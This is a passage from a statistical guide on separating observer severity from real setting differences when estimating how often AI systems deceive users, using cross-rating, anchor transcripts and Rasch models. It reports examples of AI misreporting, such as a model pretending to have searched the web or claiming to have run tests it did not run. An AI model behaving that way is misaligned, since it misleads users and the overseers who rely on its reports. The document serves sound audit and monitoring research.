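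These figures seem to argue for many scorers per transcript, but an analyst who wants a setting's average doesn't need a reliable score for each one. With *N* transcripts and *K* scores for each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{NK}$$

where σ_T is the standard deviation of real differences between transcripts and σ_E is that of the scorers' random disagreements. This assumes that every scorer handles the same share of transcripts from each setting, so that individual severity cancels in the comparison. If the organiser can pay for a fixed number of scores, *NK* is fixed and so is the second term. The first term is smallest when *N* is as large as possible, which means one score per transcript.

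In the running example, the auditors' 1,000 scores give a margin of 3.8 points if they score 500 transcripts per setting once each. If two auditors instead scored each of 250 transcripts per setting, and their flags had a correlation of 0.25, the margin would be 4.2 points. The Penda study was closer to the first plan, with two scores for about a quarter of the visits and one for the rest. Despite the low kappas, it still detected 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% interval 6.9% to 24.2%).

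The calculation changes if each transcript is expensive to prepare, for example because a lawyer has to approve its release. If preparation costs as much as *c* scores, the best number of scores per transcript is

$$K = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_T^2}}$$

With a single-score reliability of 0.25, σ_E² is three times σ_T². When preparation costs as much as one score, *K* is about 1.7, so the organiser should use two scorers. When it costs as much as four scores, *K* is about 3.5. Even when this calculation favours one scorer, some transcripts need a second scorer to show how much scorers disagree.

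Studies with other aims have arrived at different numbers of ratings per item. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, looked for the smallest number of human ratings that would reliably distinguish a simulated model that matched human raters from a slightly worse one. In one of their datasets, 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Comparing the full spread of opinion on each conversation took 1,000 ratings, and the best split was 100 ratings for each of 10 conversations. Comparing each conversation's most common rating took 5,000, at 40 per conversation. For social media comments, the same kind of comparison worked best with one rating per comment. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), which used crowd workers to check explanations of individual neurons in AI systems, settled on two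 raters for each of 90 inputs per neuron.

An auditor should therefore pay for many scorers to learn how divided people are about a borderline case, but for many transcripts to detect a 3-point difference in flag rates.

Pandita and colleagues also show why the analyst must record who gave each score. The comments came in batches of 20, and the same people rated every comment in a batch. An analysis that ignored this suggested that 500 ratings were enough for the comparison of most common ratings, while one that accounted for it suggested that 2,500 were needed.

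### What a recording leaves out

Cross-rating changes who scores a session but not what happened in it. The sandbox transcripts still contain whatever the auditors' hostile prompts provoked, so the 3-point difference includes any effect of those prompts. It is the setting effect only if the analyst counts the prompts as part of the sandbox.

Logs can also be selective. For most of their experiments, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file. They had privacy and technical reasons for this, but the sample could not include deception about the contents of an attached file. If a log covered 80% of public sessions and the auditors flagged 9% of those, the share they would have flagged across all public sessions could be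 anywhere from 7% to 27%.

Some information is available only to the person who was in the conversation. An expert reading a transcript can see that an AI health coach asked about a user's motives, for example, but not whether the question helped. *Substance over Style* (2025) compared users' ratings with experts' ratings. Thirty-one people each had five conversations with AI health coaches and rated them, and three coaching experts later scored the 155 transcripts. The intraclass correlation between users and experts, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.52 for questions about the chatbot's usability and 0.25 for questions about whether it had helped with motivation.

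Transcripts may also omit outcomes. The physicians in the Penda study saw only the clinicians' notes, and clinicians with the AI tool wrote longer ones (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490). Some of the 31.8% fall in history-taking errors may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better questions. Follow-up calls found 3.8% of patients in the AI group still unwell, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the study was too small to tell whether that difference was real.

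Scoring recordings whose live verdicts are known can show how much the missing context matters. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from a benchmark with an automated grader and 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years earlier. They did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change. They approved only 68% of the human-written ones. They lacked their usual automated tests, and standards may have shifted since the original reviews.

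METR divided the maintainers' approval rates for AI changes by 0.68 to allow for the effect of the review conditions. The adjusted rates were 24 points below the automated grader's, compared with 35 before. This adjustment assumes that the review conditions lowered approval of human and AI work by the same proportion, which METR couldn't check with these data.

The organiser can add some of the missing context to the file, such as tool outputs, earlier conversations with the same user and any known outcome, as long as scorers get the same kinds of information for every setting. Offering "can't tell" as an answer is also sensible, because a scorer who lacks the evidence to judge deception will otherwise probably mark the transcript as clean.

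### Re-running the prompts

Rescoring a recorded transcript changes the observer but keeps the system's behaviour fixed. Sending the prompts through the model again produces new behaviour, which can differ from the original even with the same model because its answers vary by chance, so it can't show whether users overlooked deception in the original answers.

Re-running prompts can help control for differences in elicitation, however. The organiser can run the auditors' prompts in the public app's environment and have the same auditors score the results, so that only the environment differs from the sandbox test. Running users' everyday requests in the sandbox instead avoids exposing a live system to hostile prompts.

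Williams and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write only the next reply. Automated graders scored these replies and, after the newer model's release, its real conversations. Because the same graders scored both, a difference in grader severity couldn't explain a gap between the forecast from the replies and the results after release.

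Some forecasts had large errors. In one form of misconduct, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers re-ran GPT-5.4's own real conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were unchanged, any systematic difference had to come from the re-run environment. Its differences from the live environment accounted for most of the largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

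A re-run environment is therefore a separate setting, and it is hardest to make realistic when the model uses tools. A stored prompt may ask the model to edit a file that has since changed, and giving an untested model access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that compared real and simulated sessions mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce.

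## Giving every observer the same anchor transcripts

Cross-rating links two groups of observers by having one score a sample of the other's transcripts. With many observers, it is often simpler to have everyone score the same small set of transcripts. These anchor transcripts can come from any setting, or the organiser can write them. A company that won't release its internal logs can still take part, because its observers only have to score the shared set.

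In the running example, suppose the users, the auditors and the monitor all score the same 200 anchors:

| Observer | Flagged in own setting | Flagged among anchors | Severity relative to users | Own setting, on the users' scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, public chat | 4% | 15% | 0 | 4% |
| Auditors, audit sandbox | 12% | 21% | +6 | 6% |
| Monitor, internal tools | 7% | 18% | +3 | 4% |

Since everyone read the same transcripts, differences among the anchor figures come from the observers or from chance. The auditors flag 6 points more than the users, and subtracting this from the auditors' sandbox figure leaves 6%. The setting effect between the sandbox and the public chat is therefore 2 points, and the internal tools have the same rate as the public chat. In the graph of observers and settings, the anchor set acts as an extra setting that every observer has seen, which makes the graph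 connected.

Subtraction treats the auditors' bias as a fixed number of points. But the auditors also flagged 1.4 times as many anchors as the users did, and their bias may be a constant ratio instead. In that case their 12% becomes 12/1.4 = 8.6%, and the setting effect is 4.6 points instead of 2. The two methods would agree if the auditors flagged the anchors as often as they flag sandbox transcripts. They differ here because the anchors contain more deception than ordinary sessions do. Anchor sets usually do, because a set with only a handful of deceptive transcripts would give a poor estimate of anyone's strictness. The analyst should choose between points and ratios before seeing the results, and report how much the choice changes the setting effect.

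Anchors measure severity but not elicitation or selective reporting. In the invented example, users reported deception in 0.5% of sessions and auditors reported it in 18%, a 36-fold gap. The auditors' prompts produced five times as much deception, the auditors recognised 1.8 times as large a share of it, and they reported four times as large a share of what they recognised. Anchors would reveal only the factor of 1.8, because observers must give a verdict on every anchor and don't choose the prompts. Correcting for that factor would leave a 20-fold gap.

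### Linking error

The anchors give only an estimate of an observer's bias, and the error in that estimate carries over into every comparison that uses it. We can model observer *o*'s score for anchor *j* as α_j + γ_o + ε_oj, where α_j is how bad the transcript is, γ_o is the observer's bias and ε_oj is the observer's random disagreement about that transcript. When two observers score the same anchor, α_j cancels from the difference between their scores. Averaged over *k* anchors, the difference has a variance of 2σ_E²/*k*, where σ_E is the standard deviation of ε_oj.

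Now let each of the two observers also score *n* transcripts from their own setting. These are different transcripts, so the real differences between them, with standard deviation σ_T, do not cancel. The estimated setting effect is the gap between the observers' own settings minus their gap on the anchors, and its variance is

$$\frac{2(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2)}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_E^2}{k}$$

The second term is the linking error. It doesn't contain *n*, so scoring more transcripts from the observers' own settings will never reduce it. Here are the standard errors of the setting effect when a single score has a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.25, so that σ_T² = 0.25 and σ_E² = 0.75:

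| Anchors | 100 own transcripts each | 1,000 own transcripts each | Unlimited own transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

In the running example, suppose the users and auditors both flag 24 of the 200 anchors, only the auditors flag another 18, and only the users flag another 6. The 6-point gap between their flag rates then has a standard error of 2.4 points. With 1,000 transcripts from each setting, the setting effect of 2 points has a standard error of 2.7 points. Even with 100,000, the standard error would only fall to 2.4, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the system behaves differently in the two settings.

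If each observer can score a fixed number of transcripts, the variance is lowest when *k*/*n* equals σ_E divided by the standard deviation of a single score. With the figures in the table that ratio is 0.87, so about 46% of the transcripts each observer scores should be anchors, which is probably much more than most organisers would plan for. If the observers' own reports already exist, all remaining effort should go to the anchors.

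Adding observers averages out their personal quirks, but not any reaction they share to a particular transcript, such as the opinion that an evasive answer in it amounts to a lie. Only adding more anchor transcripts can dilute these shared reactions.

### Examiners at separate hospitals

Medical schools have tested anchors in a design much like a nested AI audit. In an objective structured clinical exam, students move between stations, and at each one an examiner scores them on a short simulated task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient. Large schools run several copies of the exam in parallel, with different students and examiners in each, so a low average in one copy could mean weak students or strict examiners.

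*Using video-based examiner score comparison and adjustment (VESCA)* (Yeates, Maluf and colleagues, 2023) studied an exam that Keele University held in June 2021 at two hospitals about 37 miles apart. The exam had 126 students, 16 stations and eight separate groups of examiners. The researchers filmed volunteers at every station, chose four films per station, and asked every examiner to score those from their own station. They used these scores in a many-facet Rasch model to estimate each group's severity and adjust every student's result, including those of students who never appeared on film.

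The most lenient group would have scored students of equal ability higher than the strictest group by 6.9% of the scale. The two sites differed by only 1.3%. Raw averages were a poor guide to severity, since the group with the lowest one was the second most lenient. Adjustment moved 26.9% of students up or down by at least a tenth of the class ranking. Only one student went from a pass to a fail, because few students were near the pass mark.

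Examiners gave only 242 of the 512 possible anchor scores (47.3%). The rate was 31% at one site and 63% at the other, and nobody scored the films for one station. Examiners also appeared less consistent at the site with the lower rate, where the spread between groups was 6.9%, compared with 2.3% at the other site. Yeates and colleagues think these examiners may really have differed more, but that the missing scores may also have inflated the spread. Linking error would inflate it, just as thin links exaggerated the spread of firm effects in the Italian wage data.

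The method also requires examiners to score a film as they would score the same student in the room. Some examiners scored the same performance both live and on video. Their two scores differed by an average of 0.28 points out of 27, and about 95% of the individual differences lay between −6.24 and 5.67. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2021) found an average difference of 0.16 points in a 2019 exam at Keele, with a narrower range, from −1.52 to 1.85. Watching a film didn't make these examiners noticeably stricter or more lenient on average, though in the 2021 exam one examiner's two scores for the same performance could be 6 points apart.

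Because every group scored films, a video effect would distort the comparison between groups only if it differed between them. The 2023 study couldn't test whether it differed between the two sites, because all the filming took place at one site and only examiners there had seen the filmed students live.

### When adjustment makes scores worse

Real exams can't show whether adjusted scores are closer to the truth, because nobody knows how good each student is. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, therefore simulated exams with known true scores, using figures from the 2019 exam. Each simulated exam had 60 students in two schools, and they ran each condition 1,000 times. If one school's examiners were stricter, its students were better by the same amount, so the schools' raw averages were similar.

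With 12 stations, four films per station and 80% of examiners taking part, the results were as follows:

| Difference in severity between schools, % of scale | Average error of raw scores, in points | Average error of adjusted scores, in points | Change in error | Students whose scores became more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.59 | +2% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17% | 59% |
| 10 | 1.06 | 0.59 | −44% | 75% |
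| 20 | 2.00 | 0.59 | −71% | 92% |

The error of the adjusted scores is the same in every row, while the error of the raw scores grows with the difference between the schools. Adjustment removes the difference in severity but adds linking error, which is about the same size whatever the difference. If two settings have observers whose biases differ by *b*, the raw comparison between the settings has an expected squared error of *b*² plus sampling variance. The adjusted comparison has the linking variance in place of *b*². Adjustment therefore improves the estimate on average if *b* is larger than the standard error of the link, which was 2.4 points in the running example.

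Adjusting scores through a weak link can add more error than adjusting them with no link. When the simulated schools did not differ and half the examiners scored two films each, adjustment increased the error by 22%. The same adjustment with no films increased it by only 3%. With eight films and every examiner taking part, adjustment reduced the error by only 6%.

The largest increase, 42%, came from an exam with 18 stations and no difference between schools. Yeates and McCray suggest that this exam's raw scores were already more accurate, which left less error to remove. That doesn't explain why its adjusted scores were less accurate than those of the 12-station exam (an average error of 0.67 points compared with 0.59), so the 42% may reflect something particular to the simulation.

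Yeates and McCray recommend that schools use the films to monitor examiners but consider adjusting scores only when sites differ by about 10–20% of the scale. For differences of 5–10%, they would train the examiners and keep the raw scores. This caution makes sense for exams because adjusting for a 5% difference reduces the average error but makes 41% of students' scores less accurate, which would be hard to defend to them. An analyst comparing two deployment settings could reasonably adjust for smaller differences, since no individual student's score is at stake.

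Some differences are large enough to matter. Yeates and McCray cite an exam shared by four British medical schools in which average standards differed by 16.3%. The gap between the strictest and most lenient of Sunkavalli's language-model judges was even wider. But an analyst has only an estimate of *b*, which may be large by chance, so the report should give the raw setting effect, the adjusted setting effect, and the linking error.

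### How many anchors and scorers are enough

Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, took the data from the 2019 exam, deleted some of the film scores and adjusted the students' results again. They then correlated the new adjustments with the original ones:

| Film scores kept | Median correlation with the original adjustments | Range |
|---|---|---|
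| Three of the four films per station | 0.93 | 0.87–0.97 |
| Two films | 0.85 | 0.65–0.94 |
| One film | 0.52 | 0.36–0.91 |
| All four films, 70% of examiners | 0.97 | 0.86–0.99 |
| All four films, 60% of examiners | 0.95 | 0.92–0.98 |
| All four films, 50% of examiners | 0.78 | 0.29–0.93 |

The original analysis had scores from 76% of examiners. Yeates and colleagues conclude that three films, or four films with 60–70% of examiners, would have given very similar adjustments. But the correlations behind this conclusion are somewhat inflated, because each reduced data set is part of the original one. In a fairer test, which compares adjustments from two films with adjustments from the other two, the median correlation was only 0.58, so a student's adjustment depended heavily on which films the researchers chose.

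"Four films" means four for each of 12 stations, and a full group of 12 examiners could give 48 anchor scores between them. An organiser who had one auditor score four transcripts would have a far weaker link.

Other studies of rating designs offer more support for small sets. Wind and Jones (2018), in *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, simulated large assessments in which few raters scored the same work. Estimates for the people and tasks being assessed barely changed when the linking set shrank. Estimates of the raters' severity were also fairly stable but more sensitive to the set's size, which matters for an audit because the analyst needs the severities to compare settings. Yeates and colleagues report that estimates from three, six and eight linking performances in this simulation correlated at 0.99 or above. But a correlation can stay that high even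 if every auditor's estimate shifts by the same amount relative to the users', which would change the setting effect.

Giving all observers the same anchor transcripts is generally better than having different groups of observers overlap on different transcripts. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared ways of connecting raters when only some of the work gets more than one score. Standard errors were smallest when all raters scored one common set. Having two raters score everything was even more precise, but it requires much more scoring.

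Members of the public won't read 200 transcripts each, so the organiser can split the set between them. If 100 users score ten transcripts each, every anchor gets five scores. This gives the severity of users as a group, which is enough for the running example. The organiser should assign the transcripts at random, since users who pick their own may choose the ones that annoy them.

### Choosing the transcripts

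An anchor that everyone flags, or that nobody flags, can't show who is stricter. In a Rasch model with two possible verdicts, the information an anchor provides about an observer's severity is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the observer flags it. A borderline transcript with *p* = 0.5 provides 0.25 units, while one with *p* = 0.05 provides about 0.05. An organiser would need roughly five of the clearer transcripts to learn as much as from one borderline transcript.

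Observers have different thresholds, so the anchors should cover a range. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to a related method in survey research, recommends spacing the anchors evenly across the levels that respondents report. Two very similar anchors are largely redundant, and extreme ones add little, as in the guide's example of rating the mobility of someone who can run 500 miles in a day.

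Clear cases are still worth including, because an observer who misses a blatant lie has misunderstood the task or stopped paying attention. If the organiser knows which anchors are deceptive, the analyst can also estimate how often each observer detects deception (*h*) and how often they raise a false alarm (*f*). The true rate in the observer's own setting is then

$$\frac{\text{flag rate} - f}{h - f}$$

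If the auditors flag 90% of deceptive anchors and 2% of clean ones, their 12% flag rate in the sandbox implies a true rate of 11.4%. If the users flag 50% and 1%, their 4% flag rate implies 6.1%. The correction gives actual rates of deception, which ordinary overlap can't provide. But it works only if the lies in the anchors are as hard to spot as those in everyday sessions, and lies written for the purpose may well be easier to spot.

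The evidence on which anchors link best is mixed. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had every rater of an English speaking test score six benchmark tapes in addition to their normal work. Tapes of the best speakers gave the most stable links, and tapes of the weakest gave the least stable. Tapes on which a speaker's performance varied from question to question were harder to rate but worked better than consistent ones. There is no obvious reason why the advantage of good performances should carry over to AI transcripts, but the result for uneven tapes suggests that easy cases aren't enough.

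The anchors don't need the same mix of good and bad behaviour as ordinary transcripts. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* (Wind and Jones, 2018) found that a mismatch between the range of the anchor ratings and that of the everyday ratings did not systematically reduce precision. The mismatch can still bias the result if the analyst corrects the ratings by subtracting points when the observers differ by a ratio.

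*SteuerLLM* (2026), a study of language models that answer German tax law questions, shows how to draw a suitable set from existing data. To check an automated grader against human experts, the study ranked the questions by each model's score and split them into low, medium and high thirds. It then sampled at random from each third, favouring statements to which the grader had given partial credit. An organiser could do the same with provisional scores from a judge model (a language model that scores another model's outputs), treating its uncertain verdicts as the borderline cases.

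The anchor set should include transcripts from every setting where privacy rules allow it. If all the anchors come from the sandbox, only the auditors will be scoring familiar material. A mixed set lets the analyst calculate the gap between auditors' and users' scores separately for sandbox and public-chat anchors. If the two gaps differ by more than chance would explain, the observers' bias depends on the setting and no single correction will work for both.

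Before choosing the final set, the organiser can try out more anchors than necessary, as the vignette guide advises, and see how much the observers' severities change when some are left out. If dropping five transcripts reverses the severity ranking of two observers, the set is too small.

Anchors used for measurement should also be separate from examples used to train observers. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) gave a judge model three example items for each level of a rating scale, which helped it rate well. Such examples may bring observers' standards closer together. But if observers have already seen the correct score for a transcript, the score they give it reveals little about how strictly they rate new ones.

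### Presenting and replacing anchors

Observers who know which transcripts are anchors may score them more carefully. The 2019 exam tried two ways of presenting the films. Afternoon examiners were asked to score them on tablets between live students, and 90% did. Morning examiners were asked to score them online over the following three weeks, and 63% did. Yeates and colleagues found no significant difference between the two sets of scores, or in how much they varied. However, the comparison was itself nested because each session's examiners used only one method, so the gap in participation could reflect differences between the examiners as well as the method.

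Mixing anchors into the normal workload also makes them hard for observers to skip. In an AI audit, the organiser can add them, unmarked and in random order, to an auditor's queue or a monitor's log feed. The order matters because people who rate several cases in a row tend to keep their answers consistent with the first.

An anchor set also becomes less useful over time, because auditors start to recognise the transcripts and copies may end up in a judge model's training data. If the analyst only wants to compare observers working at the same time, the organiser can replace the whole set, provided everyone scores the new one. Comparisons with last year's reports are harder because they require some anchors that the same observers scored in both years.

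One solution is to replace a quarter of the set each year. Replacing most of the set each year, leaving only a small overlap, is riskier because the linking errors accumulate. With σ_E² = 0.75 and 50 shared anchors, the estimated change in an observer's severity from one year to the next has a standard error of 0.17. After four such links, each using different anchors, the standard error is 0.35. The organiser should also keep a few old anchors out of circulation so that an observer who has never seen them can score them later.

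Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, simulated a similar problem, in which a new exam shares some raters and some tasks with an old one. Uto counted the link as accurate if the total error was about as low as it would be for two exams that needed no linking. With 100 examinees and ten raters who scored everything, one shared rater and two shared tasks were enough. When only two of the ten raters scored each answer, the exams needed about six shared raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees and two of 20 raters scoring each answer, they needed at least 12.

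If about half of the shared raters and tasks changed slightly between the exams, one or two more were needed. These numbers don't translate directly into numbers of transcripts, because each shared rater scored many answers. But an organiser linking two years of audits through returning auditors and repeated prompts should plan for more overlap when the study is large, when few auditors score each transcript, or when standards may have drifted.

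### Do observers score anchors as they score their own cases?

Survey researchers have a similar difficulty when people rate themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, quote the economist Amartya Sen on health in India. People in Kerala live longest but report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical facilities are poor, report the least. Taken at face value, these answers would wrongly rank Bihar as healthier than Kerala.

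King and colleagues' remedy is the anchoring vignette, a short description of an invented person. To measure political influence, for example, they ask people how much say they have in government, then ask the same about an invented person who lacks clean water and is collecting signatures for a petition. Everyone reads the same description, so differences in their ratings of that person show how they use the scale. The method has passed at least one test against a physical measurement. In a comparison described in *Anchoring Vignettes*, people in China rated their own eyesight higher than people in Slovakia rated theirs, but an eye chart showed that the people in Slovakia saw better. Correcting the ratings with vignettes put the two groups in the same order as the chart.

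Anchor transcripts need the same two assumptions as the vignette method. One, which King and colleagues call response consistency, is that people use the scale the same way for the vignettes as for themselves. In an audit, observers must be as strict with the anchors as with their own cases. Users may be stricter with their own cases, because a person who has just lost money through a chatbot's false answer may judge it more harshly than a stranger reading the transcript would. Auditors might be stricter than usual with anchors if they suspect someone is checking their work.

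Adjustment can help even if the assumption doesn't hold exactly. Suppose the auditors are stricter than the users by γ points in their own settings and by γ′ points on the anchors. The estimated setting effect is then off by γ without adjustment and by γ − γ′ with it, so adjustment helps whenever γ′ has the same sign as γ and is less than twice as large. In the running example, γ′ is 6 points. If γ is 4, adjustment reduces the error from 4 points to 2, but if γ is 2, it increases the error from 2 points to 4. The vignette guide argues that such failures are rare because the same person with the same habits answers both questions. This seems reasonable for surveys, but less so for users who judge their own conversations as they happen and judge the anchors as bystanders.

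Kapteyn, Smith and colleagues tested this directly in *Anchoring Vignettes and Response Consistency*. They asked members of an internet panel to describe and rate their own health, and in a later interview had them rate vignettes that in fact described themselves. If people are consistent, the two ratings should match. The comparison of live and video scores in the medical exams is a similar test. For an AI audit, the organiser could disguise some sessions that an auditor scored months earlier and put them among the anchors. A systematic difference between the old and new scores would mean that the auditor treats anchors differently or that their standards have changed.

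### Do all observers read the anchors alike?

The other assumption is vignette equivalence, meaning that everyone understands a vignette as showing the same level of whatever the survey measures, apart from random error. People may still disagree about what to call that level. King and colleagues give the example of a vignette meant to show influence through elections, which some respondents take to be about personal connections. An anchor transcript can fail in the same way if the system claims to have run a test and the attached log shows that it didn't. An auditor who can read the log sees a lie, while most users see a helpful reply. This difference in expertise would inflate the auditors' estimated severity, making the correction too large for everyday conversations that contain no logs.

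*Slipping anchor*, a study of vignettes about health, proposes tests of both assumptions, including a condition that must hold if vignette equivalence is true. A condition of this kind is easy to check with transcripts. If observers read the anchors alike and differ only in severity, the gap between any two anchors should be about the same for every observer. Suppose the auditors rate two transcripts 8 and 5 for deceptiveness. Users who rate them 6 and 3 are 2 points more lenient on both, so a single correction works for both ratings. Users who rate them 3 and 6 must have read at least one of them differently. The organiser should look at that transcript and probably drop it. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand, 2007) provides more formal methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. No check of this kind can detect a misreading that shifts every anchor by the same amount,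 because it looks the same as a difference in severity.

Recent comparisons of human and AI raters suggest that a single severity figure per observer will often not be enough. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (2026) compared human scores for 1,423 articles with scores from three language models. Humans gave higher scores than the models for sampling, but lower scores for evidence that the measurements were valid. Averaging over all the criteria would hide part of both differences. This is a reason for an audit to use separate anchors and a separate correction for each kind of misconduct.

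Raters can also differ in how much of the scale they use. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact* (2026), humans and three language models scored the same 101 items. The median total was 16 for the humans, 18 for Claude and Gemini, and 19 for ChatGPT. The middle half of ChatGPT's scores ran from 15 to 21, while Claude's ran from 17 to 19. Subtracting 3 points from ChatGPT's scores and 2 from Claude's would align both medians with the human one, but ChatGPT's scores would still be much more spread out than Claude's. With enough anchors of varying quality, the analyst can estimate this difference in spread as well as the difference in medians.

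Giving judge models the same detailed instructions doesn't remove the need for anchors. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* (2026), two language models used identical guidelines to score four models' answers to the same 40 clinical cases, and the two judges' scores still differed systematically. Each judge was also one of the four models. A judge may score its own answers more leniently than others', so its severity on other systems' transcripts may not apply to its own. If a company's monitor comes from the same model family as the system it watches, the anchors should include transcripts from that system as well as from others.

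## Estimating observer and setting effects from overlapping reports

Once some observers have reported on more than one setting, by moving between settings or by scoring recordings, the analyst can split each difference between reports into a setting effect and an observer effect. For a small grid of observers and settings, this takes only subtraction.

Take the original nested reports of 4%, 12% and 7%, and suppose the auditors also score random samples of recordings from the public chat and the internal tools:

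| Observer | Public chat | Audit sandbox | Internal tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 4% | no report | no report |
| Auditors | 9% | 12% | 10% |
| Monitor | no report | no report | 7% |

The auditors' row gives the setting effects. On the auditors' scale, the public chat stands at 9%, the internal tools at 10% and the sandbox at 12%. The columns give the observer effects. Users flag 5 points less than the auditors on the public chat, and the monitor flags 3 points less than the auditors on the internal tools. Each gap between the original reports now splits in two:

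| Gap between original reports | Size | From the setting | From the observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors in the sandbox, users on the public chat | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Auditors in the sandbox, monitor on the internal tools | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitor on the internal tools, users on the public chat | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The settings stay in the order that the original reports suggested, but the widest gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 3.

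The grid has five figures and the additive model has five unknowns, so no figure is left to test additivity. A sixth figure would provide a test. For example, the model predicts that users would flag 4 + 3 = 7% of sandbox transcripts.

### Regression with an indicator for each observer

When there are more figures than unknowns, subtraction can give more than one answer. Suppose the users do score some sandbox transcripts and flag 8%. The setting effect between the sandbox and the public chat is then 4 points by the users' scores and 3 points by the auditors'. A regression gives the estimate that best fits all the scores, which is 3.5 points if every cell has the same number of transcripts.

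The data for the regression have one row per score. For score *j*, the model is

$$y_j = \mu + \sum_s \beta_s S_{js} + \sum_o \gamma_o O_{jo} + \varepsilon_j$$

The indicator *S* is 1 if the score comes from setting *s* and 0 otherwise, and *O* is defined the same way for observer *o*. One setting and one observer are the baseline and have no indicator. With the public chat and users as the baseline, the five-cell grid gives μ = 4. β is 3 for the sandbox and 1 for the internal tools, and γ is 5 for the auditors and 2 for the monitor.

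If the scores are yes-or-no flags, the analyst can use ordinary regression, which adds effects in percentage points, or logistic regression, which adds them in log-odds. The auditors' flag rate is 3 points higher in the sandbox than on the public chat, and their odds of flagging a transcript are 38% higher. Adding 3 points to the users' 4% rate gives 7%, while raising their odds by 38% gives 5.4%. Both models fit the five cells perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the data which is right.

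This method suits a study with a few observers who have each scored many transcripts. It makes no assumption about how severity varies among observers, so it still works if the strictest observers tend to work in one setting. Zhang and Esposito used it for the interviewing agent and expressed their results on reviewer A's scale.

The method works badly for observers with few scores. If a user has scored three transcripts and flagged none, logistic regression estimates that user's severity as minus infinity.

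### Treating observers as random draws

A mixed model avoids this problem by assuming that the observers' severities come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *t*. The program estimates *t* from the data and pulls each observer's estimated severity towards zero, multiplying it by

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2/n}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of a single score and *n* is the number of transcripts the observer has scored. With *t* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, the model keeps 56% of an observer's apparent severity after five transcripts and 96% after 100. This suits a panel of several hundred users who have each scored a handful of transcripts.

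The mixed model assumes that severity is unrelated to setting. Suppose ten observers score only public-chat transcripts, ten others score only sandbox transcripts, and two score both, with 100 transcripts per observer in each setting. With the same *t* and *s*, the mixed model gives 84% of the weight to the two observers who cover both settings and 16% to the comparison between the two groups of ten. If the sandbox group is stricter by one unit on average, the estimated setting effect is 0.16 units too large. Regression with indicators would avoid this bias by using only the two observers who cover both settings, and its standard error would be only slightly larger, at 0.10 instead of 0.09.

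When the data include both auditors and users, the analyst can add an indicator for each type of observer and treat individuals as random draws within their type. The analyst then no longer has to assume that auditors are as lenient as users, but at least one type must have reported on both settings.

Three or four observers are too few to estimate *t* well, and differences in severity may not be the main problem. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emotional text from eight AI systems. Dropping one annotator changed the top-ranked system in two of three cases. One annotator's ratings rose by 0.33 points for every additional emoji, while another's hardly changed. A random effect for severity can't correct for annotators responding to different features of the text.

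Mixed models can also include other groupings, such as batches of transcripts. A judge model often scores several transcripts in one prompt, and its scores within that batch may all be a little high or low. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models yes-or-no scores with a random effect for each batch, and with terms for the start of a batch and the influence of one score on the next. If all the sandbox transcripts are in one prompt and all the public ones are in another, the batch effect can't be separated from the setting effect. Mixing the settings within each batch prevents this.

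### Ordered ratings and the many-facet Rasch model

Observers often rate transcripts on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for deceptiveness, instead of flagging them. Ordinary regression would treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may be wrong. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the steps from the data:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{score} = k)}{P(\text{score} = k-1)} = \theta_t + \gamma_o - \delta_i - \tau_k$$

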